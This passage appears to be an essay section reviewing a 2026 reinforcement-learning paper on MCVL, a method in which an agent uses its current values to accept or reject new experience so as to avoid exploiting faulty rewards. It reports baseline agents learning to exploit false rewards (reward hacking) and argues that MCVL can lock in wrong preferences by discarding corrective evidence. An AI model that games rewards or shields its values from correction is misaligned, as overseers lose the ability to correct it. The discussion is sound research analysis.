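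These arguments come from everyday cases, and nobody in the exchange tested them. Each implies that desire has little effect on what people see once they look. But the Bitcoin owner can still avoid checking the price on days when he expects it to fall. An inflated estimate then persists because no data corrects it, as in a learner with gaps in its data, except that here the learner created the gaps.

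### Letting present values decide what to learn

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method meant to stop agents from learning to exploit faulty rewards. The agent uses its current values to decide whether to learn from each new experience, which puts the realistic agent's rule into practice.

MCVL keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, alongside the usual value estimates. When a new transition arrives with a reward close to the prediction, the agent stores it and learns as usual. If the reward differs by more than a set threshold, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself. It trains one on its stored experience and the other on the same experience plus the new transition. It then runs both resulting policies for n steps and scores each one as

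r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + ... + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where r̂ is the predicted reward and Q is the agent's value estimate. Both scores use the agent's present reward model and estimates, which stay fixed during the test. If the copy that learned from the transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. Otherwise it discards it and restarts the episode.

In one test, Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. Collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. Double DQN learned to collect the false reward. An agent using MCVL predicted that learning from this reward would lead it to push the box down, which scored poorly under its current values, so it rejected the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, while the ordinary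 learners exploited the faulty rewards.

The agent first needs experience without the exploit, so that its values start out roughly right. In Box Moving, 300 training steps of this were enough in every run, but without any, MCVL did no better than Double DQN. The agent also has to forecast far enough ahead. A version that compared the policy before and after each training step was unreliable, because by the time the policy changed, the value estimates were already higher for the exploit.

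It is less clear how much the test itself contributed. When Opryshko and colleagues removed it and froze the reward model after the initial training, the agent matched the one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Of the other two, only Absent Supervisor allowed a fair comparison, and removing the test there led to a collapse. All but one of the experiments also ran the forecast policies in the true environment, whereas a deployed agent might have only a learned model.

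The paper's guarantees depend on the accuracy of the scores. If each score is within ε of the policy's true return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower that return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. These guarantees cover one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up.

The same test can preserve an inflated estimate. Suppose arm A of a slot machine paid 5 during the initial training but now pays 1, while arm B pays 2. The agent pulls A, expects 5 and receives 1. A copy that learns from this result would switch to B, which the agent currently values at 2, while a copy that ignores it would stay with A, which the agent still values at 5. The agent therefore discards the result, pulls A again, and discards the next result too. Occasionally trying B doesn't help, because B pays exactly what the agent expects.

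This inflation is durable because it persists while the agent goes on learning from everything it accepts. Unlike the greedy agent's leftover error at the slot machine, it also reduces the agent's reward. The guarantee doesn't prevent it, because the score for A is off by 4, which makes the permitted margin 8. MCVL blocks the evidence that would change the agent's choice. If learning from the result would have lowered A's estimate only to 3, both copies would have chosen A and the scores would have tied, so the agent would have accepted the result.

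The agent would also reject an unexpectedly high reward. If a third arm that it values at 0 suddenly gave a reward of 10, the copy that learned from this would choose that arm, which is still valued at 0 under the present estimates, so the agent would reject the experience. MCVL blocks false rewards in the same way, so it can preserve estimates that are too low as well as too high.

Opryshko and colleagues warn that badly calibrated starting values can entrench bad preferences, but their experiments don't start from deliberately inflated ones. The closest evidence comes from the version with a frozen reward model and no test. In one of ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy found errors in the reward model that later experience could not correct. The predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.
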